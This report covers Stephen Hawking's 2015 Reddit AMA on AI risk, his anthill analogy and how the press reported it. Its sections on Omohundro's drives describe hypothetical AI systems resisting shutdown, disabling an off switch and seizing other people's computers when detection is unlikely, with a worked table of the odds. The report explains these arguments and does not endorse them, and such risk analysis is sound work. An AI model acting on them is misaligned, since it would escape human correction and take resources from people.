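# Stephen Hawking's 2015 Reddit AMA and the claim that the risk from AI is competence, not malice

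## Hawking's warnings about AI and the setting up of the Reddit session, 2014 to July 2015

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, known for his work on black holes. In October 2015 he answered questions about artificial intelligence from users of Reddit, a discussion website, and told a teacher of AI that the real risk from the technology was competence rather than malice. The session was an AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", a Reddit format in which users post questions to a guest and vote on them. AI was not Hawking's field, but by then he had been speaking about it in public for more than a year, usually alongside people who worked on it.

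In this report, a superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI has aligned goals if pursuing them gives people what they want, and misaligned goals if it does not. For example, a route planner set to minimise driving time has aligned goals while its user wants the fastest road. If she would rather take a slower road to avoid an icy mountain pass, the same goal is misaligned, even though the program has not changed.

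### The 2014 article and the BBC interview

The statements that led up to the AMA began on 1 May 2014 in The Independent, a British newspaper. In *Stephen Hawking*, an article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". The headline opened with the name of Hawking, the most famous of the four authors, but only Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, worked on AI. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at MIT.

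The four argued from physics that no law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, so superintelligence is possible. They gave no date for it beyond a loose reference to the coming decades. They then took up Irving Good's 1965 idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, a runaway process now known as an intelligence explosion. Such machines might outwit financial markets and human leaders, or develop weapons that people could not understand. The four argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

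They wanted more research. They wrote in The Independent that little serious work on these risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named four. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one of the four, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article. Tegmark had also co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Hawking served on its scientific advisory board.

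Seven months later, Hawking stated the worry in a sentence that journalists quoted for years, saying that the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported it from an interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. According to the BBC, the subject came up because the interviewer had asked about his new communication system. Intel had built it with help from the British company SwiftKey, whose software learned how Hawking wrote and suggested his next word. Hawking called the primitive AI of the day very useful, but he feared AI that could match or surpass humans. It would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate," he said, while people, held back by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

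The news agency AFP carried a slightly longer version of the quotation, in which the famous sentence begins "But I think". In the AFP story, which Space Daily republished as *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), the reporter added a comparison that Hawking had not made, likening his scenario to the "Terminator" films, in which machines wage war on humanity.

The comparison with films was easy to make because Hawking had explained why humans would lose a contest with such a machine (it improves faster than they can) but not why there would be a contest at all. The article in The Independent likewise describes what the machines could do but not what they would be trying to do. Readers who wanted a motive had to supply one themselves, and they could easily find one in films. Hawking added an account of the machine's goals in the AMA.

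Some people in the field disagreed with him straight away. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". He also conceded that nobody could know whether a machine beyond human intelligence would help us, sideline us or destroy us. An AI expert argued in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that Hawking was wrong. Hawking's warning got more attention than these replies. Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think, and its prompt cited Hawking's words and the international headlines they had made, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind wrote in their essay that doomsday images in the media were not very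 surprising, given how Hollywood portrayed AI.

### The January 2015 letter and its headlines

FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI from 2 to 4 January 2015 and published an open letter on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER in Cambridge, lists Hawking among the first signatories, along with the presidents of two of the field's main scholarly bodies and the heads of AI research at several large companies.

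The letter is short and mild. In four paragraphs, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes steady progress in AI and mentions the eradication of disease and poverty as conceivable benefits. It then recommends more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", with the gloss that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That last clause is a demand for aligned goals in everyday words. The letter contains no call to slow down or stop anything, and the word "superintelligence" does not occur in it. The darkest phrase is "potential pitfalls". (FLI has since gone a good deal further: in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.)

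Many readers learned of the letter through headlines such as the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, which nearly reversed the request, since the signatories wanted research expanded. At the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he said it was decades away. An IFLScience picture caption said leading thinkers were urging action "to prevent the creation of terminators". AFP had also mentioned the Terminator in December, but its report on the letter, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was more restrained. It listed among the topics for research the possibility of AI systems that no longer align with human wishes.

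The body of the BBC story was more accurate than its headline. Much of the alarm came from Hawking's December interview. After summarising the letter, the reporter turned to "the dangers of a rampant AI" and quoted the interview, including the line about the end of the human race. A reader could easily have thought that the signatories had endorsed that line.

That habit was a main target of Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a furious column published the same week. It accused the BBC and CNET of covering the letter without interviewing anyone who had helped to draft it, and of filling the space with recycled quotations from Hawking and Elon Musk, who were talking about "a subject that is neither of their specialties". Popular Science interviewed two of the people behind the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI,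 was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the text, said that one purpose was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems.

As an example of a sensible research problem, Selman said that AI systems often receive fairly high-level goals, and that researchers should make sure the systems do not reach them by "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". He meant existing kinds of software, such as a mortgage lender's system that digs too deep into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law. Hawking described a very similar worry that autumn, about a system that does what it was set to do in a way nobody wanted. The two men differed over scale and urgency. Selman thought superintelligence was a suitable subject for "a few people" and doubted that extra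 computing power would produce any explosive growth in ability.

The column is right about the headlines but less reliable about the people behind the letter. Its writer played down FLI's interest in superintelligence, as he admitted in an update after Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, dates that gift to 15 January, four days after the letter came out. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints an exchange in which the teacher complained to Hawking that the media presented his views as a belief in "evil AI". The complaint was fair as far as the letter went, because journalists had added the idea of evil, but Hawking had said that AI could end the human race.

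### The weapons letter

On 27 July 2015, the day the AMA opened for questions, newspapers reported another open letter that Hawking had signed. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and its organisers presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Two days later Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories.

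This danger differs from the one in the BBC interview. An autonomous weapon that selects and kills its targets may be doing exactly what its owners want, and any malice is theirs. The press did little to distinguish the two dangers. The Guardian illustrated its story with a still from the Terminator films, as the copy in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) shows. Anyone who came to Reddit from the news that day could have just seen Hawking's name beside a picture of a killer robot.

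### How the AMA came about and how it worked

The AMA was part of #maketechhuman, a marketing campaign that Nokia, the Finnish telecommunications company, and the magazine WIRED had started in March 2015 with an AMA by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. They billed it as a global debate about technology. In his opening post on Reddit, quoted in Lachenal's *Stephen Hawking’s Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking disclosed that he was "part of a campaign enabled by Nokia".

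The sponsors' publicity contributed to inaccurate reporting. The press release, Nokia (2015), opened with Hawking cautioning that AI "could spell the end of the human race if left unchecked", which added the last three words to the BBC sentence. It also said he had signed the January letter "along with tech luminaries Elon Musk and Bill Gates". The sponsors repeated the claim about Gates in October, as did CNNMoney in *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*, published by KSL.

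Gates is not among the signatories that FLI lists as prominent, although Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak are. Nor is he among the earliest signatories, whom AI Magazine printed in the order they signed when it published the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Both lists are partial, and the letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures, so his absence doesn't quite prove that he didn't sign. But FLI is very unlikely to have had his signature and left him off a list that includes graduate students, so the claim that he signed is almost certainly a mistake. Gates later signed a much starker text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

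An ordinary AMA happens live over one or a few hours, and Hawking could not write fast enough for that. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a motor neurone disease that had left him almost completely paralysed, and he wrote by picking words from a scrolling computer screen. UPI (2015) put his rate at about 15 words a minute. Feltman (2015), in *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, put it at a few words a minute at most. A hundred-word answer would take him about seven minutes at 15 words a minute and over half an hour at three, not counting time to think or revise.

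The moderators of r/science, the section of Reddit that hosted the session, therefore split it in two. Under the procedure in their note, preserved in *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), users would post questions and vote for their favourites, Hawking would choose the ones he felt able to answer, and the moderators would paste in his replies once he had written them, at a date still to be decided. Questions opened on 27 July and closed on 4 August. The choice was Hawking's, although some press reports gave the impression that the most popular questions would go to him automatically. Because he picked the questions and had more than two months to work on the wording, his answers were not off-the-cuff, unlike his remarks to the BBC.

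The thread drew more than 4,000 comments within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* (2015). Nokia's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the final figure as over 9,000 and includes the sponsors' claim that this was the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history. CNNMoney reported the 9,000 comments as 9,000 questions, which overstates the number of questions because Reddit comments also include replies and arguments between users.

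Many of the early questions strayed from the announced subject, AI, to black holes, other universes and what Hawking's inner voice sounded like to him. Darrow (2015), in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, reported that the questions about AI included whether it needed an international watchdog like the one for atomic energy, and whether programmers should build in a drive for self-preservation. Professors and graduate students who had studied AI wrote some of the most popular questions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?*, and many participants doubted that AI was a threat to humans at all.

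## What Hawking was asked and what he answered, October 2015

Hawking's answers appeared on Reddit on the morning of 8 October 2015, according to PR Newswire's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology* (2015). Six were about AI, and Tegmark reprinted them four days later with the full questions. Several of the questioners had scientific training and doubted that AI was as serious a threat as Hawking thought.

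### The teacher's question

The teacher's classes on AI, machine learning and robotics all eventually had what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that the media exaggerate the dangers of AI, and that the real danger is "edge case unpredictability", as in any complicated, half-understood program. An edge case is an unusual input the programmers did not plan for, such as a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights in front of a self-driving car. In the teacher's view, the software has no motives or feelings, and all it does is "(ruthlessly)" try to optimise a function that its own programmers wrote. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk disagreed, so the teacher asked Hawking how he would put his beliefs to the class, whether the two views were reconcilable, and whether it was naive to dismiss "evil AI".

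Hawking told the teacher "You're right," but agreed only that the media often misrepresent people and that malice is not the problem. He wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, he said, "and if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project in an area with an anthill. The teacher probably doesn't hate ants, but the project would flood the anthill anyway. Hawking added, "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants."

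The two disagree about what sort of failure to expect. An edge case is a fault, and ordinary engineering makes such faults rarer through more testing and a better understanding of the code. Hawking was describing a system with no fault of that kind. A route planner that directs a driver into a lake has a bug. But if she asks for the fastest road and it sends her over an icy pass, it is working as designed, and making it better at finding fast roads won't help her.

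But the teacher had already made half of Hawking's argument. Hawking feared that people would get the function slightly wrong and an AI would optimise it ruthlessly. The two views are therefore largely compatible, although Hawking did not say so, or say whether he thought the teacher naive.

### The logic of the anthill

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.
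2. Its goals differ from ours in some respect.
3. It gives no weight to what we lose.
4. So when our interests lie in the way of its best plan, it carries out the plan and harms us as a side effect.

Hawking never stated the third step. It comes in with the dam builder, who does not count the ants at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made an argument that supports the second step in January, in his contribution to the Edge.org collection on thinking machines. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) argues against expecting a very intelligent machine to work out for itself what is good. It starts from David Hume's point that no description of how the world is settles how it ought to be. A mind's preferences are therefore information beyond what it knows. If a mind prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe full of paperclips,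 reversing that one preference gives another possible mind that knows just as much.

This shows only that bad goals are possible. To argue that they are likely, Yudkowsky relied on a different point, that programmers get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted. In his example, programmers train an AI on pictures of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile and everything seems fine, but once it is capable enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

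Some invented numbers illustrate how little the third step requires. Suppose the dam is worth 100 to its builder, the ants lose 5 if the water covers them, and a detour that spares them lowers the dam's value to 99. The builder multiplies the ants' loss by a weight, w, so flooding the anthill is worth 100 − 5w. The builder takes the detour only if w is greater than 0.2, because only then is flooding worth less than 99.

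| Weight on the ants' loss (w) | Value of flooding | Value of the detour | Builder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counts it like his own) | 95 | 99 | Detour |
| 0.1 (cares slightly) | 99.5 | 99 | Flood |
| 0 (indifferent) | 100 | 99 | Flood |
| −1 (malicious) | 105 | 99 | Flood |

At w = 0, the builder refuses even a detour that would lose it a hundredth of a point. Malice means a w below zero, so the ants in the valley drown even without malice. Malice would matter to ants elsewhere, because the malicious builder in the last row would give up as many as 5 points to flood an anthill that the dam would otherwise leave dry, and the indifferent builder would not. The builder in the second row cares about the ants, but not enough to save them.

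Competence determines whether the dam gets built, but it does not affect w. A builder who is indifferent to ants endangers them only if he is able to build dams, and the danger grows with the number of rivers he can dam.

The ants in Hawking's comparison happened to live in the valley that was to be flooded, which does not explain why humanity would be in an AI's way. (The ants also could not talk to the builder, which is one reason Katja Grace of AI Impacts distrusts the comparison.) To apply the argument to people, Hawking needed a reason to expect an AI's plans to conflict with human interests, and he gave one in reply to two other questions.

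### Survival and resources

One user asked whether an AI would have the drive to survive and reproduce that evolution gave living things, and whether it would be a threat without that drive. A biologist argued that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured whatever reproduces most. An AI has no such history, the biologist wrote, so there is no reason to suppose it would be interested in reproducing, and it might turn out to be "a sort of benevolent God".

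Hawking gave both the same reply, word for word, except that the biologist's copy opens with an extra sentence agreeing that people should not assume an AI will have the goals of an evolved creature. He wrote that a designed AI can in principle have any goals, but that an extremely intelligent one "will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", because both improve its chances of achieving its other goals, and that humans may lose their resources as a result. Goals pursued because they help achieve another goal are called instrumental goals. This argument meets the biologist's objection, since it gives a reason for competition that does not depend on natural selection. Hawking did not address the other half of the question, whether the threat outweighs the benefits.

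Hawking credited the idea to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Omohundro (2007) argued against the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He defined "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he was not claiming that they are inevitable. Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as the main example in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture.

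A system that picks whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal gains by improving itself, because a better algorithm helps it from then on. It also gains by removing inconsistencies in its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by its own standards. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come close to maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. They would also protect their goals from change, apart from some odd cases he listed, because new goals could lead them to act against their present ones. For example, if an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to love burning books, the agent will go on to destroy what it now values.

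Hawking used only the last two drives on Omohundro's list, self-protection and resource acquisition. A chess robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent being turned off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter, and a goal such as winning at chess includes no concern for whoever owned them before. Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the first point. Stuart Russell later made the same point in Scientific American with the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, which gives it a reason to disable its own off switch.

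A second illustration with invented numbers shows why the particular goal matters so little. A system has one computer, which allows one attempt at its task. Nine of other people's computers would allow nine more independent attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The last two columns give the odds of success if the system tries to take the nine computers and there is some chance that people catch it and switch it off before it starts.

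| Goal | One computer | Ten computers | Ten, with a 50% chance of getting caught | Ten, with a 90% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a chess opening | 30% | 97% | 49% | 9.7% |
| Design a better battery | 10% | 65% | 33% | 6.5% |
| Find a cure for a rare disease | 1% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 0.96% |

None of the three goals mentions computers, but a system can achieve more of each with more computers, and it achieves nothing if somebody switches it off. Stealing computers improves the result in every row when the chance of getting caught is 50%, and in none when it is 90%. A clumsy system therefore has a reason not to steal them, but a very able one, which people seldom catch, does not. This is why Hawking's qualification "extremely intelligent" matters.

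The reasoning fails if one computer is already certain to achieve the goal, or if the system gives enough weight to the owners' loss. It also depends on the kind of system. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, noted that Omohundro assumes self-improving AIs that maximise utility, under conditions such as free-market competition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) denied that algorithms could be dangerous in the way Omohundro suggests.

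### Good's intelligence explosion

Another user asked Hawking whether a creature could become more intelligent than its creator, and at what point people should decide that an AI was intelligent enough. Hawking replied that a creature clearly can surpass its creator, because humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. These are not very good examples, because neither the apes nor Einstein's parents designed their offspring. A better example would have been a chess program that beats its programmer.

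Hawking said the line he was asked about is the point where an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. It could then improve itself without human help, which might lead to machines "whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

Irving Good, a British statistician, made this argument in a 1965 paper, and Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes its central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth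 century.

I. J. Good was keener than Hawking on ultraintelligent machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by declaring that the survival of man depends on building one early. But he had already seen the danger and called for aligned goals in 1959, 56 years before the AMA. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the "explosion" could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

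Good's reasoning shows that improvement can lead to further improvement, but it does not determine how fast. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better at design, and the first redesign takes a year. If better designers work proportionally faster, the redesigns take 1 year, then 0.91, then 0.83, and infinitely many would fit into 11 years. This is an intelligence explosion, though physical limits would end it sooner. If each improvement is also harder to find, so that every redesign takes a full year, ability doubles roughly every seven years, which is fast but leaves time to react. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, ability levels off about 21% above where it began.

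Hawking wrote only that we "may" face an intelligence explosion. The anthill argument does not require one, because it depends on the size of the gap between AI and human ability, not how quickly it opens. A slower rise would give people more chances to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it.

### Timing and jobs

A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science told Hawking that the idea of machines threatening human existence seemed very foreign and nowhere near possible. The graduate asked whether Hawking was warning about current machine learning or about something that would inevitably come in the distant future.

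"The latter," he answered, though he did not accept that it was distant. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would come within the graduate's lifetime. He was right about the lack of consensus. In a poll of AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference that January, the median answer was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. Hawking argued that the uncertainty was a reason to start learning how to make human-level AI beneficial, which might take decades. He thought its arrival would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

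A user asked whether automation would put large numbers of people out of work, or whether they would always find more to do. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything we need, the outcome depends on how things are distributed. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure", or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobby successfully against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend was towards the second, but he gave no figures. The machines in this answer do what their owners want and the conflict is between people, so matching an AI's goals to its owner's would not resolve it.

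Tegmark raised a related worry that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He said that whoever first built a superhuman AI could become the richest person in the world and gain enormous power without anyone voting for it.

### Where the anthill came from

Tegmark told the story of the dam and the ants in the same interview. The story also appears, in sentences almost identical to Hawking's, on the Future of Life Institute's introductory web page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

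| | Tegmark in Scientific American | Hawking in the AMA | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast | "It's not that you hate ants" | "isn't malice but competence" | "isn't malevolence but competence" |
| The person | "an evil ant-killer" | "an evil ant-hater" | "an evil ant-hater" |
| The project | "this big hydroelectric plant" | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | "a hydroelectric green energy project" |
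| The goals | "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" | "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble" | "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we have a problem" |
| The lesson | "so that we don't end up being those ants" | "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants" | "never place humanity in the position of those ants" |

The overlap is too extensive to be a coincidence, and it includes a second answer. Hawking urged the graduate to start research now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the same advice, except that it has "some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch the AI on.

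The idea behind the story is much older than any of these texts. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire", a line Russell quotes in Scientific American. The best-known statement of AI's indifference to people is Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you" and simply has another use for your atoms. The line comes from a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). A Korean translation of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, follows a draft from 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006), so the line may be two years older than the book. Russell made the point about competence in a 2014 comment on Edge.org, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, where he said the danger was a machine's ability to make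 good decisions, not any emerging consciousness. Neither Yudkowsky's line nor Russell's comment mentions an anthill.

It is harder to establish who first wrote the version with the dam. Tegmark's interview appeared in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American, so he had probably told the story before Hawking's answers came out on 8 October. But Hawking had been able to work on his answers since the summer, and could have written this one before Tegmark spoke to the magazine. The two web pages are undated, and their current versions both link to material from 2017, so their text may come from Hawking's answer, or he may have copied an earlier version of the pages.

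The two men had also shared text before. The web pages' list of what a superintelligence might do closely follows the one in a 2014 article in The Independent that both men helped write. Tegmark is perhaps the more likely author, since he ran the institute whose pages repeat the story and told it in conversation as his own. But the shared wording does not prove this, and no source establishes who the author was.

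## How the answers were reported and reused, October 2015 to 2026

### WIRED's press release

On the day Hawking's answers appeared, WIRED issued a press release with excerpts through PR Newswire, and several reporters worked from it rather than from Reddit. WIRED cut the teacher's question from about 190 words to 21. In the shortened version, the teacher says the media tend to present Hawking's views as a belief in "Terminator-style" evil AI and asks how he would present them himself. The full text in Tegmark shows what else WIRED removed.

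| Exchange | On Reddit | In the press release |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's question | Gives the teacher's own view of the danger, then asks four questions | Asks one question, prompted by the media |
| Reply to the teacher | Ends with advice for students | Ends with the ants |
| Reply to the graduate | Opens with "The latter" | Opens with the lack of consensus on dates |
| Reply about jobs | Opens with "If machines produce everything we need" | Opens with "The outcome will depend" |
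| Replies about survival and resources | Explain, with credit to Omohundro, why an AI might compete with people | Missing |

The first two cuts matter most. A reader of the release could not tell that the questioner taught AI, or that the questioner thought the danger came from ordinary software faults instead. The teacher had also asked what morals to pass on to the class, and Hawking had replied that students should think about how to ensure AI's "beneficial use" as well as how to create it. Without that sentence, his answer ends with the drowned ants and sounds much bleaker.

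The other cuts removed qualifications and reasoning from Hawking's answers. "The latter" was his only direct statement that he was not warning about the machine learning of 2015. Without the condition that machines produce everything we need, his remark about a fully automated economy became one about jobs in general. Without the Omohundro replies, the release doesn't explain why an AI's plans would clash with ours. Press releases have to be short, but WIRED kept Hawking's favourite song and film.

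The release is easy to trace by its spelling. WIRED's copy of Hawking's answer has "super intelligent", where Reddit has "superintelligent". The Independent's main story, CNNMoney's report and Feltman's piece for the Washington Post all use the two-word spelling and WIRED's rewritten questions. Feltman told readers that she had obtained the answers "ahead of time" and that the rest would follow on Reddit, so she could not check them against the full exchange.

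UPI and the World Economic Forum used the Reddit text, and the Forum kept the advice to students. Quartz seems to have drawn on both the Reddit text and WIRED's version. It printed the Omohundro reply, which WIRED had left out, but began the answer about jobs exactly where WIRED did.

### The headlines

The Independent headlined its main story with the claim that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", with humans in the position of ants. This makes cleverness itself the danger and omits both Hawking's condition about misaligned goals and his view that AI might also turn out very well. The reporter also wrote that computers could become so competent that they "kill us by accident". This rules out malice, but "by accident" isn't quite right, because the dam builder in Hawking's analogy knows that the valley will flood and builds anyway.

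Other editors preferred the answer about jobs. Quartz ran a headline about robots "making society more unequal", and the World Economic Forum used "Technology seems to drive inequality", in quotation marks although those weren't Hawking's words. Both are fair summaries of his last sentence on the subject. The Independent, which also ran the story about the ants, published a second one titled *Stephen Hawking says robots could make us all rich and free*, but the reporter added that we are "more likely to end up poor and unemployed". That is a stronger claim than Hawking's, which described the trend "so far". The reporter also cited a 2013 Oxford study that put 47 per cent of jobs at serious risk of automation within 20 years. Hawking's three-sentence answer proposed no policy, but the story included a proposal to tax companies that replace their staff with robots and to pay everyone a basic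 income.

The boldest version was HuffPost's *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*. Mic's *Stephen Hawking Says Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover* made the same contrast, and City AM made it with "super-wealthy technology-owners" in place of capitalism. World Socialist Movement's *Cooking the Books* pointed out that Hawking never used the word "capitalism", but added that he might as well have. That seems partly fair, since in his bad outcome the owners of the machines lobby to keep the wealth. But "not robots" has no basis in what he wrote. He was answering a user's question about unemployment, and he did not rank that danger against the one in the anthill answer.

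A third group led on a joke. Asked which mystery he found most intriguing, Hawking had replied "Women", and said his PA reminded him that they should remain one despite his PhD in physics. Feltman's headline quoted the remark more or less correctly, and UPI's was also about the mystery. CNNMoney opened with "Stephen Hawking is a romantic" and expanded PA to "physician assistant", where UPI had the much likelier "personal assistant". UPI's report was nevertheless one of the more careful ones. It mentioned the teacher and kept "The latter", and it also found space for a Canadian who wanted to know if Hawking remembered watching *Wayne's World 2* in a Cambridge video shop in 1995. (He didn't.)

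The headline of Allen's story for the technology site eTeknix, *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"*, reversed Hawking's argument, although the first paragraph quoted his sentence about malice and competence correctly. The reversal can't have been a typing error, because Allen went on to say that Hawking "also" feared robots that are too efficient, and that we need a middle ground between too little competence and too much. Allen also mistook the user's question about unemployment for one that Hawking had put to Reddit.

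The mistake is understandable, because people usually worry about incompetence in machines, as the teacher did, and a warning against competence looks like an error. Hawking's sentence makes sense only with the next one, about goals. The same inversion appeared two years later in the Otago Daily Times, which reprinted Andrew Anthony's interview with Tegmark for The Observer. There Tegmark's worry is "not malevolence but incompetence", but in the next sentence he says that a superintelligence is by definition very good at attaining its goals.

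### Reactions from people worried about AI

Tegmark introduced his copy of the exchange by saying the answers had been "all over today's world news", and listed MSNBC, the Huffington Post, The Independent and Time. He did not mention that some of those reports included claims Hawking hadn't made.

On a web forum where Yudkowsky's readers discussed the session, one commenter called it a huge success and said proper discussion of AI risk was now officially mainstream. The commenter, who had given money to the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, was especially impressed that a popular gadget website had cited Omohundro, but that citation was an exception. Newspapers that relied on WIRED's release, which didn't mention Omohundro, reported the ant analogy without the argument about survival and resources.

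Another commenter thought Hawking had made his point well but wanted a short explanation of why goals go wrong, so they posted a condensed version of a parable by Yudkowsky. Someone in a wheelchair asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear, which grants the wish. Adding conditions doesn't help much, because the wisher would have to list everything they care about, and one omission could be fatal. The only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's values.

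A third participant objected that this generalised from a single example to all genies. A five-year-old's mother is a safe granter of wishes, the objector wrote, but the child still does better by naming a flavour of ice cream than by trusting her to guess. The first person replied that the mother is safe because her goals are so close to the child's. They were arguing about why the people who set an AI's goals couldn't simply get them right, which Hawking had left out of the anthill answer.

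### The Luddite award

The most public criticism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. It gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century, to whoever it thinks has done most to obstruct innovation. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominations, two of which included Hawking, first among "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse and again among advocates of a ban on killer robots. Other nominees included the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and states that had banned red-light cameras.

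ITIF (2016) reported on 19 January that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of a public vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Hawking nor Elon Musk was personally a Luddite, but complained that they had demonised AI in the popular imagination. He argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which "is likely to erode support for more research". This argument concerns the effects of Hawking's warnings, so it could be correct even if the warnings were true. The only remark Atkinson quoted was Musk's, about "summoning the demon". Neither of ITIF's announcements mentions the AMA, in which Hawking had rejected the idea of a malicious AI.

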